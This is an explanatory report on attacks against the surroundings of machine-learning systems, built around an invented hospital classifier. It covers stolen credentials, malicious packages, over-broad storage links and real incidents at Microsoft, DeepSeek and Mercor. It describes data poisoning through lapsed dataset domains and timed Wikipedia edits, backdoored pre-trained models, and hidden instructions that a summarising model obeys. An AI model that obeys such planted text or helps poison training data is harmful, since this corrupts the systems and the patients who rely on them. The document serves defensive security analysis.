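# Conventional attacks on the environment around machine-learning systems: training data, software and hardware supply chains, and operational disruption

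## What surrounds a model: data, software, machines and the people who run them

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build and run one, an organisation needs stored data, other software, fast processors, and staff and suppliers authorised to use them. An intruder who wants to steal, corrupt or disable the model can attack any of these by the usual methods of computer crime, such as using a stolen password, a malicious software package or an unpatched server. These attacks are conventional because their first step would work equally well against an ordinary file or program in the same place. Attacks on learning, such as altering an image so that the model misclassifies it, are studied as a separate field.

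Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide what an attacker can reach into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware. In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from seven other countries published joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which adds the services an organisation buys from third parties.

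In an invented example, a group of five hospitals wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. At each step somebody controls the component in use, and opening it takes a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. People type passwords, but programs mostly present keys and tokens, which are long strings of characters in a configuration file or in memory. Unless the owner has added further checks, anyone with a copy of the string has the access.

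### Collecting, storing and labelling the images

The X-rays are first stored in each hospital's imaging archive, which its radiology and IT departments control. Every night, a scheduled program logs in to the five archives with its own account and password and copies the new images and their reports. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the settings of such a program help determine what a dataset contains. Someone who edits one routing rule, for example to skip one ward's portable scanner, can change the mix of images without changing the archives or the training code.

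The copies go to storage that the group rents from a cloud provider. The provider runs the disks, the group's data team decides who may read and write, and a storage key gives access to all the copies. According to the guidance from New Zealand's NCSC, training data is often sensitive. Organisations tend to keep it in one location so that the training program can fetch it efficiently. Patient images that were kept behind five sets of hospital controls are now also stored together behind a single set of controls.

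A classifier learns from inputs paired with their correct answers. To get those answers, the group hires a contractor whose radiologists log in to a labelling platform with individual accounts and label every image. The platform holds a token that lets it fetch images from the store and write labels back. The data team then removes duplicates and splits the result into training data for the learning, validation data for tuning the settings along the way, and test data for a final check.

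### Software and models from outside

To set up her machine, a data scientist at the group installs a framework, a library of ready-made operations for building and training models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. She installs it with a single command from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which is a package registry, a public site from which people install software libraries. The framework relies on other packages, which rely on more, and the installer downloads them all automatically. Each is a dependency, a piece of software that another piece needs. Nobody at the hospital controls these packages, which belong to their maintainers. A maintainer needs a credential, called a token, to publish a new version, but the data scientist needs none to download it.

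She does not want to train a model from scratch either. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, this takes more resources than any other training procedure, and typically only a few organisations do it; others start from what those organisations release. So she goes to a model hub (a public site, such as Hugging Face, for models and datasets) and downloads a model that a university laboratory trained on everyday photographs. Most of the download consists of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and any configuration, template or code the laboratory included with them make up the model file. The laboratory's account on the hub controls that file, and anyone with the laboratory's upload token can replace it. The data scientist will then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on X-rays until the weights suit the new task.

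By this point she has files from many strangers on a hospital machine, and some of those files are programs. If one of these programs is malicious, its author gains code execution, which is the ability to run their own instructions on someone else's machine. Those instructions usually run with the same rights as the person who started the program, so if she starts it and can open the image store, the author can too.

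### Training, release and serving

Training an image model takes billions of arithmetic operations, so the group rents accelerators, processors that do many operations at once. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs). They come as a cluster, a set of networked machines that scheduling software manages as one pool. The group sends its training program to the cluster in a container, which bundles the program with the libraries it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. This isolation matters because the provider may be running other customers' work on the same hardware.

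Containers also make it harder to know what software is running. Engineers normally build a new container on top of someone else's, which is itself built on another. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the finished container depends on everything in every layer, though no single list declares it all. Control of the cluster is split between the provider, which maintains the machines, and the hospital's engineers, who decide which jobs run on them, using a key to the group's cloud account.

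The run takes six days. Every hour the program writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state that training can resume from after a crash. The checkpoints go into the group's cloud storage, so the training job must hold a storage key that permits writing as well as reading. A separate tracking service, with its own access token, records the settings and results of each run.

When the model looks good enough, it goes to a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, package and release software or models. The pipeline runs the model on the test images and compares its accuracy with a threshold. A senior radiologist then has to approve the result. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of how organisations develop and operate models, describes similar release gates that combine automated evaluation with manual review. After approval, the pipeline packs the model into a container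 and sends it to the serving machines. To run unattended, the pipeline needs credentials, which let it reach more systems than most other machines in the organisation can. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, such pipelines commonly hold credentials for package registries, for stores of models and containers, and for the clusters that run live services.

Serving is the daily use of the model. A program on the hospital's servers loads the weights, accepts a new X-ray from the radiologists' viewing software and returns a probability. Hospital IT controls the servers through an administrator account, and the viewing software sends a key with each request. Most of what runs on the servers is ordinary software. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) lists the learned component alongside programs that control access, prepare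 the input, process the output and monitor the whole system. Another ordinary rule decides which version of the model answers a request. An administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can edit that rule to switch versions without changing any model file.

Finally, suppose the group pays an outside company for a language model that turns the probability into a draft sentence for the patient's report. This adds another provider and another key. The radiologists' corrections go back to the image store for the next round of training, so a fault late in the chain can end up in the training data.

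### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort the harm that can come from all this into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, three terms defined in United States law. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. The federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* includes both definitions. The glossary entry *availability* from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same law's wording to define availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

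The hospital group loses confidentiality if a former contractor whose storage key still works copies the X-rays along with the patients' names. Copying doesn't alter the files, so the data team may learn of it only from access logs, if it kept any.

A pneumonia-detection model loses integrity if someone with write access to the labels marks two thousand pneumonia cases as healthy before training begins. Someone who can overwrite the model file between the final test and the release does the same harm more directly. The test report then accurately describes the original model, but not the one in use.

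A radiology classifier loses availability if an intruder deletes its checkpoints on the fifth day of a six-day training run, or if the serving machines go down and radiologists have to read scans without it.

Integrity and availability are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A classifier that reports pneumonia in every X-ray still runs and responds promptly, but its output is useless. Kawamoto and colleagues put loss of integrity and loss of availability under a single heading in their classification of damage, which seems sensible for a learned component.

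### What draws intruders, and what lets them in

Large organisations have sensitive files and powerful machines, and a machine-learning project tends to gather them in one place and connect them. In the hospital example, the image store holds chest images from five hospitals. The accelerators are expensive enough that an intruder can profit from using them without reading any files. New Zealand's NCSC mentions a 2024 case in which users who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it. The hospital project, though small, also uses credentials for the archives, the store, the labelling platform, the cloud account, the tracking service, the build pipeline, the serving machines and the language-model provider.

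An intruder who has compromised one machine or credential can use it to reach others, which is called lateral movement. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, notes that intruders may do this with legitimate credentials and the system's own tools, which can be harder to notice than software they bring along. In the hospital, a hostile package running on the data scientist's machine could find her storage key. The intruder could use the key to open the store and find a configuration file containing the pipeline's token. With that token, the intruder could publish to the serving machines and so reach the clinic, using a genuine credential at every login. This route is invented, but real attackers have sought similar credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the attackers who published a backdoored release of the LiteLLM package in early 2026 used it to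 collect cloud credentials, remote-login keys and cluster secrets.

Attackers often get in through something the organisation itself brought in from outside. Smith and Ingram write that most organisations find it difficult and expensive to collect and label enough data, so they turn to public or commercial datasets, and that they use pre-trained models because these are efficient and adapt well to new tasks. Hugging Face alone holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which also cites earlier work showing that the dependencies of language models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

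Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference collection of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every role from data import to monitoring, and traced their dependencies. The projects directly declare 4,664 packages, and the number rises to 11,508 when those packages' own dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the dependencies another 309 million, so a team that reviewed all the code in the projects it chose would read only about a fifth of what it runs. That proportion is probably a better guide than the totals, because no hospital would run all 48 projects and the count is incomplete. It omits indirect dependencies for C and C++ components, as well as links that appear only when a program runs, such as reliance on a GPU driver.

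It is also hard to say in general who has to be trusted. Kawamoto and colleagues list twelve assets in the life of a system, from data sources to outputs, and ask who might supply each one. Four have only one possible arrangement, six have two and two have three, which multiplies out to 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations. Each combination puts a different set of people in a position to tamper. The hospital group is one of them, and its arrangement looks like this:

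| Component | Who controls it | An intruder could read | An intruder could change | An intruder could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging archives and nightly import | Each hospital's radiology and IT departments | Patient images and reports | Which images enter the dataset | The supply of new images |
| Image store | Data team, on a cloud provider's disks | The whole collection | Images and labels | Training, by deleting data |
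| Labelling platform | Contractor and platform supplier | Images sent for labelling | Labels | Labelling |
| Framework and packages | Outside maintainers and the registry | Files and keys on machines that install them | Programs that use them | Installation and new builds |
| Pre-trained model | Its publisher and the model hub | Little, since it is public | Weights, or code shipped with them | New downloads |
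| Training cluster | Cloud provider and hospital engineers | Data, weights and keys in use | The training job | The run, or other work on the accelerators |
| Checkpoints | Data team, on a cloud provider's disks | The weights | The state from which training resumes | Recovery after a crash |
| Build pipeline | Hospital engineers | Keys for release | What reaches the serving machines | Releases, including repairs |
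| Serving machines | Hospital IT | New X-rays and results | The answers, or the version that gives them | The classifier |

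## What makes an attack conventional, and where the line blurs

Suppose an intruder steals the hospital group's storage key and uses it to relabel two thousand pneumonia cases as healthy. A security engineer would call this a stolen credential, and a machine-learning researcher would call it data poisoning, a change to training data meant to change what the model learns. Both are right, because the first term describes how the intruder got in and the second describes what the intruder did next.

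### The substitution test

The earlier definition of a conventional attack can serve as a working test for telling those two descriptions apart. The test is whether the attacker's entry step would still succeed if an ordinary program or file replaced the model or its training data, in the same location and with the same permissions. If it would, the attack is conventional. If the step would fail because it works only on something that learns from data or computes a learned function, it is an attack on learning.

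The entry step is when the attacker first gains something the owner did not mean to allow. Opening a store with a stolen key counts, but sending an X-ray through a hospital's public form does not, because the hospital invited people to send them.

Most attacks are easy to sort this way. A stolen key that opens the image store would also open it if it held invoices, so the theft is conventional. A fraudster might instead change a few pixels in an X-ray, too slightly for a radiologist to notice, so that the classifier reports a healthy lung. The changed pixels would have no effect on a program that sorted scans by date, so this is an attack on learning.

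Hand-written programs also have blind spots. A spammer who finds out which words a filter blocks can misspell them. But the fraudster chose the pixels to suit the numbers this particular classifier had learned, and there is no reason to expect a hand-written rule to react to them in the same way.

Stealing a model by copying its weights from a server is a conventional attack. Sending the model many inputs and using its answers to build a copy is an attack on learning, because the attacker has to infer a learned function. Kawamoto and colleagues make the same distinction.

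### Means and effect

The test classifies the means of an attack and leaves its effect open. An effect is conventional if it is a loss that the owner of any computer might suffer, such as copied files, malicious code or a service that stops. It is an effect on learning if the model learns the wrong thing or computes the wrong answer. Means and effect can combine in four ways:

| | Conventional effect | Effect on learning |
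|---|---|---|
| Conventional means | An intruder uses a stolen key to copy patients' X-rays | An intruder uses a stolen key to change labels, and the classifier learns to miss pneumonia |
| Attack on learning as the means | Someone disguises malware so that a learned detector lets it through, and it runs on the victim's computer | Someone alters an X-ray so that the classifier reports a healthy lung |

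The disguised malware comes from a real case described in *Odyssey*, a MITRE technical report (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021). Researchers got past Cylance, a security product that uses machine learning to recognise malware, by adding extra strings of characters to malicious programs. The programs behaved as before, but Cylance no longer caught them.

Winder and colleagues argue that attacks on machine learning are new, but that their consequences fit the categories security specialists already use for other software. For example, an input crafted to make a model run very slowly denies service by using up resources. In Smith and Ingram's account, intruders who used to want higher privileges, access to more machines and sensitive files can now also target a model's output, for instance by flooding its users with false alarms or making it less accurate. The two claims are compatible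 because Winder and colleagues are mainly discussing new methods of attack, while Smith and Ingram are mainly discussing new harms that intruders can cause with familiar methods.

The effect matters most for repairs. An accounts department can restore an altered invoice from a backup, but a data team that restores altered labels must also retrain the classifier that learned from them. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such damage can last. Staff find it hard to tell the results of tampering from a model's ordinary errors. Organisations may retrain a model rarely or never, and if they retrain it on the same tampered data, the fault comes back.

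### Seven hard cases

Relabelling the pneumonia cases with a stolen key is a conventional attack, even though its whole purpose is to corrupt learning, because the same key would have let the intruder falsify a payroll. In Herpig's example, an attacker deletes every picture of a blue-eyed person from a collection of criminals' photographs, and a face-recognition system trained on the rest may then let blue-eyed criminals pass. That attack is conventional for the same reason. A radiologist at the labelling contractor who enters false labels from her own account is also committing conventional fraud, since a dishonest clerk could falsify a ledger in the same way.

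Some publishers distribute an image dataset as a list of web addresses, and users download the images themselves. If the owner of a listed domain lets the registration lapse, an attacker can buy the domain and put different images at the old addresses. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats this as data poisoning. By the substitution test, the attacker's way in is conventional, because an ordinary program that fetched its logo from the same address would also receive the attacker's image. The defence is also ordinary. The publisher releases a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and users check their downloads against it.

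An edit to a public wiki is harder to classify. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the attacker needs no unauthorized access. The attacker can time a false edit so that a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copies the page before volunteers remove the false text. The copy then contains text that the wiki's editors would have rejected. An offline encyclopaedia made from the same copy would contain the same falsehood, so the method of entry is conventional, and a delay between edit and copy could have prevented it. If the attacker instead publishes the text on a personal website and the crawler collects it, as the crawler's owner intended, the attack is on learning, because nothing goes wrong until a model learns from the text.

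Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. An attack that exploits this is conventional because it works like a malicious macro in an office document, and it can succeed even if the weights in the file don't work.

Hostile text aimed at a language model is harder to classify. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that is supposed to summarise the text obeys the instruction instead. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects, say, a name. In both cases the target receives data and instructions through the same channel, which is a reasonable argument for calling hostile text conventional. But by the substitution test it is an attack on learning, because the attacker depends on the model having learned to follow instructions wherever they appear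 in its input. A program that counted the words in the email would not obey the instruction, and neither would a carefully written database program, because programmers can send commands and data separately.

When an attacker manipulates a model, the consequences may still depend on an ordinary software mistake. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software, in which a component meant for arithmetic let attackers run any code they liked. Getting the model to write hostile code is an attack on machine learning, but that code can run only because the component executes whatever the model writes, which is a familiar security mistake.

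Attackers can sometimes flip individual bits in a computer's memory, and they can target those that hold a model's most influential weights. Choosing the bits requires knowledge of the model, but the method of entry is conventional because the memory is equally vulnerable whatever it holds. Kawamoto and colleagues likewise list fault injection, the deliberate triggering of errors, among conventional threats.

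The test is hardest to apply when a coding assistant built on a language model recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker registers the invented name with a package registry and waits for someone to install it. If a reliable lookup program replaced the assistant, nobody would ask for that name, which suggests an attack on learning. But the attacker never manipulates the assistant. The attack works because anyone can register an unclaimed name, and it would work just as well on a programmer who copied a misprint from a manual. It seems better to call the attack conventional and to treat the assistant as the source of the mistake. A check against a list of approved packages would stop the installation in either case.

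### How existing schemes draw the line

Published classifications sort attacks by other criteria, so the same attack can appear under quite different headings. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, go by component. Their five headings cover the following:

- Learned models: models that someone has poisoned during training, models whose weights someone has altered afterwards, and model files that carry malware.
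- Specialised data: datasets from outside, which suppliers or insiders can corrupt, and also hostile text aimed at language models.
- Software infrastructure: frameworks, their dependencies and the pipelines that build them.
- Run-time environment: the set-up in which a model runs, and the conversion of a model from one set-up to another.
- Hardware: chips with hidden malicious circuits, and ways of reading a model from a processor's memory or connections.

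Engineers often convert a model to fit a smaller device by quantising it, which means storing its weights less precisely, for example as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that this rounding triggers bad behaviour. That is an attack on learning, because the rounding changes a learned function. An intruder who tampers with the conversion program attacks the same part of the system, but by conventional means.

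Dividing attacks by component helps an organisation decide which team should investigate a problem, but it is less helpful for choosing a defence because a single heading can contain both kinds of attack. Under learned models, for instance, Smith and Ingram discuss both a file that runs malware and a model with a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. A scanner for malicious code may catch the malware, but it will miss the backdoor because the model's weights contain no malicious code.

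Herpig's 2019 division separates the training and deployment environments from the outside world, based on who is in control. In those two environments, the defender legitimately controls the model's inner workings and can generally install safeguards. The training environment includes any rented cloud service used for training. Some stages lie on the border with the outside world, including data collection and online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use. The division shows where defences can go. For example, the hospital group cannot stop a stranger from buying a lapsed domain, but it can check what it downloads. Herpig also distinguishes the means of an attack from its effect, though not in those words. He points out that the training environment consists of regular IT systems, so intruders can enter it by traditional attacks and then interfere with the training data and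 the classifier.

Vassilev and colleagues define their scope by what an attack exploits. They cover attacks that take advantage of the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional security taxonomies. This is close to the substitution test, except that they consider the attack as a whole. The lapsed domain therefore falls within their scope, because the new images matter only if a model learns from them. They classify attackers partly by what an attacker can control, such as the training data, the source code or the model itself. In their scheme, an attacker who gained that control with a stolen password would have the same capability as one who gained it through a careless supplier.

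Kawamoto and colleagues distinguish conventional attacks from machine-learning attacks by whether the harm comes about through a trained model. They define data poisoning by what the attacker manipulates and how this affects the model, regardless of how the attacker got in. They also describe ATLAS, a framework from Microsoft, MITRE and others that lists the tactics and techniques used at each stage of real attacks. Dividing an attack into stages works well for intrusions that mix both kinds, because an analyst can record a stolen password at one stage and poisoned data at a later one without choosing a single label for the whole intrusion.

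The schemes disagree most clearly about poisoning that comes through a supplier. Take an intruder who breaks into the hospital's labelling contractor and falsifies the labels before the contractor delivers them:

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the falsified labels belong |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Ingram | The component | Specialised data, which they consider vulnerable to supply-chain attacks and insiders |
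| Herpig (2019) | The defender's control | Data acquisition, between the outside world and the training environment |
| Vassilev and colleagues | The property the attack exploits, then the attacker's aims and capabilities | Data poisoning, which they discuss as a supply-chain attack |
| Kawamoto and colleagues | The asset manipulated and the harm done through the model | Data poisoning, however the intruder got in |
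| Substitution test | The entry step | Conventional means with an effect on learning |

Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, uses the broadest definition of a supply chain, which includes all the data, tools, services, software and hardware used to develop a model until it is ready to deploy. By that definition, the hospitals' own imaging archives are part of the supply chain, and someone who poisoned them would be attacking it without involving an outside company.

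Supply-chain attacks seem to have been hard to place in the NIST taxonomy. Its text has a section on them that covers both poisoned data and poisoned models. But according to a blog post by Cisco, whose staff helped write the taxonomy, the diagram of attacks on generative models leaves them out because they are not specific to a model. Two analysts using different definitions could count different numbers of supply-chain attacks in the same set of incidents, so a total means little unless the definition is given with it.

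### Is the line artificial?

The most serious objection to the substitution test is that real intrusions combine both kinds of attack. Someone who wants a backdoor in the hospital's classifier might steal a key, study the training images, alter some of them and later submit an X-ray containing the trigger. The hospital has to deal with all of these steps, so debating whether the attack is conventional could look like a waste of time. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of real vulnerabilities that support considering data and model supply chains, software, networks and storage together. A strict division might even do harm if the security department and the data team each assumed that the other was responsible.

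This is a good argument against sorting whole intrusions or departments into two categories, but a weaker one against sorting individual steps. The theft of the key is conventional, and an extra login check or a key that expired sooner might have prevented it. Neither control would stop the X-ray with the trigger, which arrives as a normal request from an authorized user, so the hospital needs to know which step it wants to stop before it chooses a control.

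Vassilev and colleagues match defences to attacks in much the same way. Hash checks counter the lapsed-domain attack, and scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps with some of the other supply-chain risks. They write that defenders need new methods for poisoned models, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of a backdoor.

The distinction is least useful when the supplier is the attacker. If the university laboratory had planted a backdoor in the pre-trained model before releasing it, the attack would be conventional by the substitution test, because a dishonest software company could hide a backdoor in an ordinary program and the hospital would install it just as trustingly. But ordinary checks would do little good. The file's hash would match because the file is exactly what the laboratory released, and a code scanner would find nothing because the fault is in the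 weights. Fine-tuning on X-rays might not remove the backdoor either, since Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived further training. They advise treating models as untrusted components and designing the rest of the system so that a bad output does limited harm. In the hospital, that could mean that a radiologist still reads every scan the classifier labels healthy.

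## Access to training data and stored weights

Many of the attacks described so far begin with a stolen key to the hospital group's image store. The harm a thief can do depends on the rights the data team gave that key. Storage services let an owner grant the rights to read, write (add or overwrite) and delete files, together or separately.

An intruder with read access can copy patients' records or, at a company that develops language models, trade secrets such as the questions it pays experts to answer and how it grades their answers. Even if the owner cancels the access key within an hour, the intruder still has the copies.

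An intruder with write access can relabel training examples, add false ones or replace a model file. The data team can find and repair the damage if it has kept a clean copy and compares the current files against it.

An intruder with permission to delete files can destroy the collection, though the data team will notice quickly. Unless the store keeps earlier versions, withholding that permission doesn't prevent the loss if the intruder can still overwrite files, because they can replace every X-ray with an empty file.

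Few programs need all of these rights. The nightly import needs to add images but not to open old ones. The training job needs to read images and write checkpoints, but not to change the labels. If the data team has limited the import program's key to adding files, someone who steals it can add false cases but can't copy patient records. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the rights its work requires.

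### How a sharing link works, and how it fails

In Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, a customer's storage account holds containers, which hold files. An account key gives full access to everything in the account, so its owner should rarely share it. But a research team that wants strangers to download its models cannot register each of them beforehand. Azure therefore offers a shared access signature (SAS), a web address that includes permission to access the files.

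The person who creates the link chooses what it covers (one file, one container or the whole account), what a visitor may do there and when the link expires. Software on that person's computer writes these choices into the address and signs them with the account key by adding a code that only a holder of the key could compute. When a visitor opens the link, the storage service checks the code. If the code is correct and the link has not expired, the service allows the visitor to do what the link permits without checking the visitor's identity.

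Anyone who finds the address therefore has the access. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published in 2023 by the cloud-security firm Wiz, describes further weaknesses in links that cover a whole account. Users sign these links on their own computers, so Azure has no record that the links exist, and the account still looks private to an administrator. Azure also sets no upper limit on the expiry date. An administrator can cancel a link only by replacing the account key, which also breaks every other link signed with it.

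Microsoft (2023) recommends links that last an hour or less, and says that owners can attach a link to a stored policy and cancel it by removing the policy. This doesn't contradict Wiz, because the policy works for links to something within a container. The one-hour limit suits a program that can request a fresh link whenever it needs one, but not a public download page, where the link has to work for months. Wiz's advice to keep public files in their own storage account is more practical for such a page, because a badly made link then exposes nothing else.

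### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

On 20 July 2020, Microsoft's AI research team posted a link of this kind on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, so that outsiders could download image-recognition models. The link gave access to the entire storage account and let visitors overwrite and delete files as well as read them. It expired in October 2021, and the next day the team extended it by thirty years. Wiz found it in June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and both companies published their accounts that September.

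Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. The claim about internal services seems slightly inconsistent with the passwords to Microsoft services that Wiz found, unless those passwords no longer worked.

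Write access probably mattered more than the size of the leak. The GitHub page told readers to download a model from this storage account and load it with a script. For almost three years, anyone who noticed that the link allowed writing could have overwritten that model, and later visitors would have trusted the replacement because it came from Microsoft's account. Wiz points out that model files in that format can also carry code. Neither company reports that anyone tampered with the model. Microsoft's post covers what outsiders could read and doesn't discuss whether anyone had changed a file.

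Microsoft could have caught the mistake earlier. Its regular scan of its public code for exposed secrets had flagged the link, but the finding was marked as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed the cause of that error and widened the scan to cover any link that grants too much access or lasts too long.

### An open database and a breached supplier

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just drawn worldwide attention. "Within minutes" of starting, according to Fortune (2025), they found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and keys to DeepSeek's services. Anyone who connected to the database had full control over it. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries and that DeepSeek promptly closed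 the database after hearing of the exposure.

Wiz's account does not show that DeepSeek trained models on these logs, so the case is firm evidence of a leak but weaker evidence of access to training data. The exposure would also have given attackers a chance to poison a model if DeepSeek had fed the logs into later training, as the hospital group does with its radiologists' corrections.

Access rights can also be too broad inside an organisation. In April 2026 Meta started a programme, the Model Capability Initiative, that collected detailed data about its employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), the company paused it in June after the data had become visible to the whole company. This exposure did not require an intruder, but when every employee can read a data store, a thief needs only one employee's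 password to read it too.

The best-known case of 2026 involved Mercor, a company like the labelling contractor in the hospital example but far larger. It has nearly five million skilled people registered, whom it calls experts, and connects them with companies that need data to train AI. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. In late March, intruders got into Mercor's systems through a compromised release of LiteLLM, the software package mentioned earlier.

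Mercor has confirmed some of what followed. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts in June, says that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) says that "only a very limited subset" of the experts had sensitive information affected and that it has no evidence of fraud. The update doesn't say how many people that is, but even one per cent of five million would be 50,000.

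Estimates of the amount taken come from parties with reasons to make it sound large. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to the news site The Record. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, summarises a legal complaint that cites public reporting for a total of a little over 4 terabytes: 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. Lapsus$ also published samples that, according to Fortune, appear to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

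The loss of trade secrets is the least certain part of the breach. In April, Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that the intruders might have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor said in June that the effect on customer information had been very limited, because many customers work on their own platforms, and that all frontier labs (the companies building the most advanced models) had increased their work with it. The claim about frontier labs is hard to reconcile with Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta stopped using Mercor after a security review. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also attributes the loss of Meta to the breach. One possible explanation is that Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

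Everything Mercor has confirmed concerns the reading of data. In its two statements, Mercor doesn't say whether the intruders could also have written to the data it was preparing for customers, which is the first thing a buyer of training data would want to know. Mercor says it gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so some customers may know.

### Changing a dataset without breaking in

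Some attackers can change training data without any credentials. Section two used two examples, the lapsed domain and the badly timed wiki edit, to test what counts as a conventional attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described both in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and measured how much of a real dataset an outsider could control and what it would cost.

Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, publishers of very large image datasets often list web addresses instead of distributing the pictures. A user may download the pictures years after the publisher last looked at the pages. The published list also includes a caption for each address, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the picture but not its caption.

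To find lapsed domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of images per dollar. A selection of their results:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Complete downloads per month |
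|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already hosted on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

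The download figures come from a second measurement, in which the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. They returned only an error message. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

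The researchers tested the effect in their own laboratory on a copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those images for $1,000. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a chosen picture to the category the researchers wanted. Attempts to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture succeeded more than 90% of the time.

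To see whether anyone had carried out this attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. These results are moderately reassuring about those two datasets up to 2022, but the sample could have missed an attacker who changed a few images on a small domain.

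### The price of checking hashes

Carlini and colleagues propose the hash check described earlier as a defence against lapsed domains. But web images often change for innocent reasons. A site may recompress, crop or resize them, and changing a single byte completely changes a cryptographic hash. In August 2022, the researchers found that 183 million images in LAION-400M, about 45% of the dataset, differed noticeably from the originals, according to a model that compares images by appearance. These changes had happened within nine months of the version used for comparison. A strict hash check would have rejected all of these images, along with any that looked the same but had been saved again in a slightly different form, so a user could lose close to half of the data to stop an attack on 0.01% of it.

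COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which are more tolerant than cryptographic hashes because they stay the same when an image changes only slightly. But an attacker can construct a different image with the same perceptual hash, so these hashes are better at detecting accidental changes than deliberate ones. Hashes of either kind help only if the downloader checks them. FaceScrub comes with cryptographic hashes, but nearly all of the programs people use to download it don't check them.

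Carlini and colleagues report that they notified the datasets' maintainers, who then added the recommended check to six of the ten, and that they supplied a patch for the most popular download program. Three large datasets released later still had no hashes. For a small dataset, or one that a company may legally copy, storing the images themselves avoids the problem.

### Timing an edit to a snapshot

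False text can enter the official copy of Wikipedia, so hashes don't help there. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and instead offers snapshots, which it makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time has little chance of getting into a snapshot. But the program that makes the snapshot goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the program's progress. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict to the minute when the program would reach a given article, and could make the false edit just before then.

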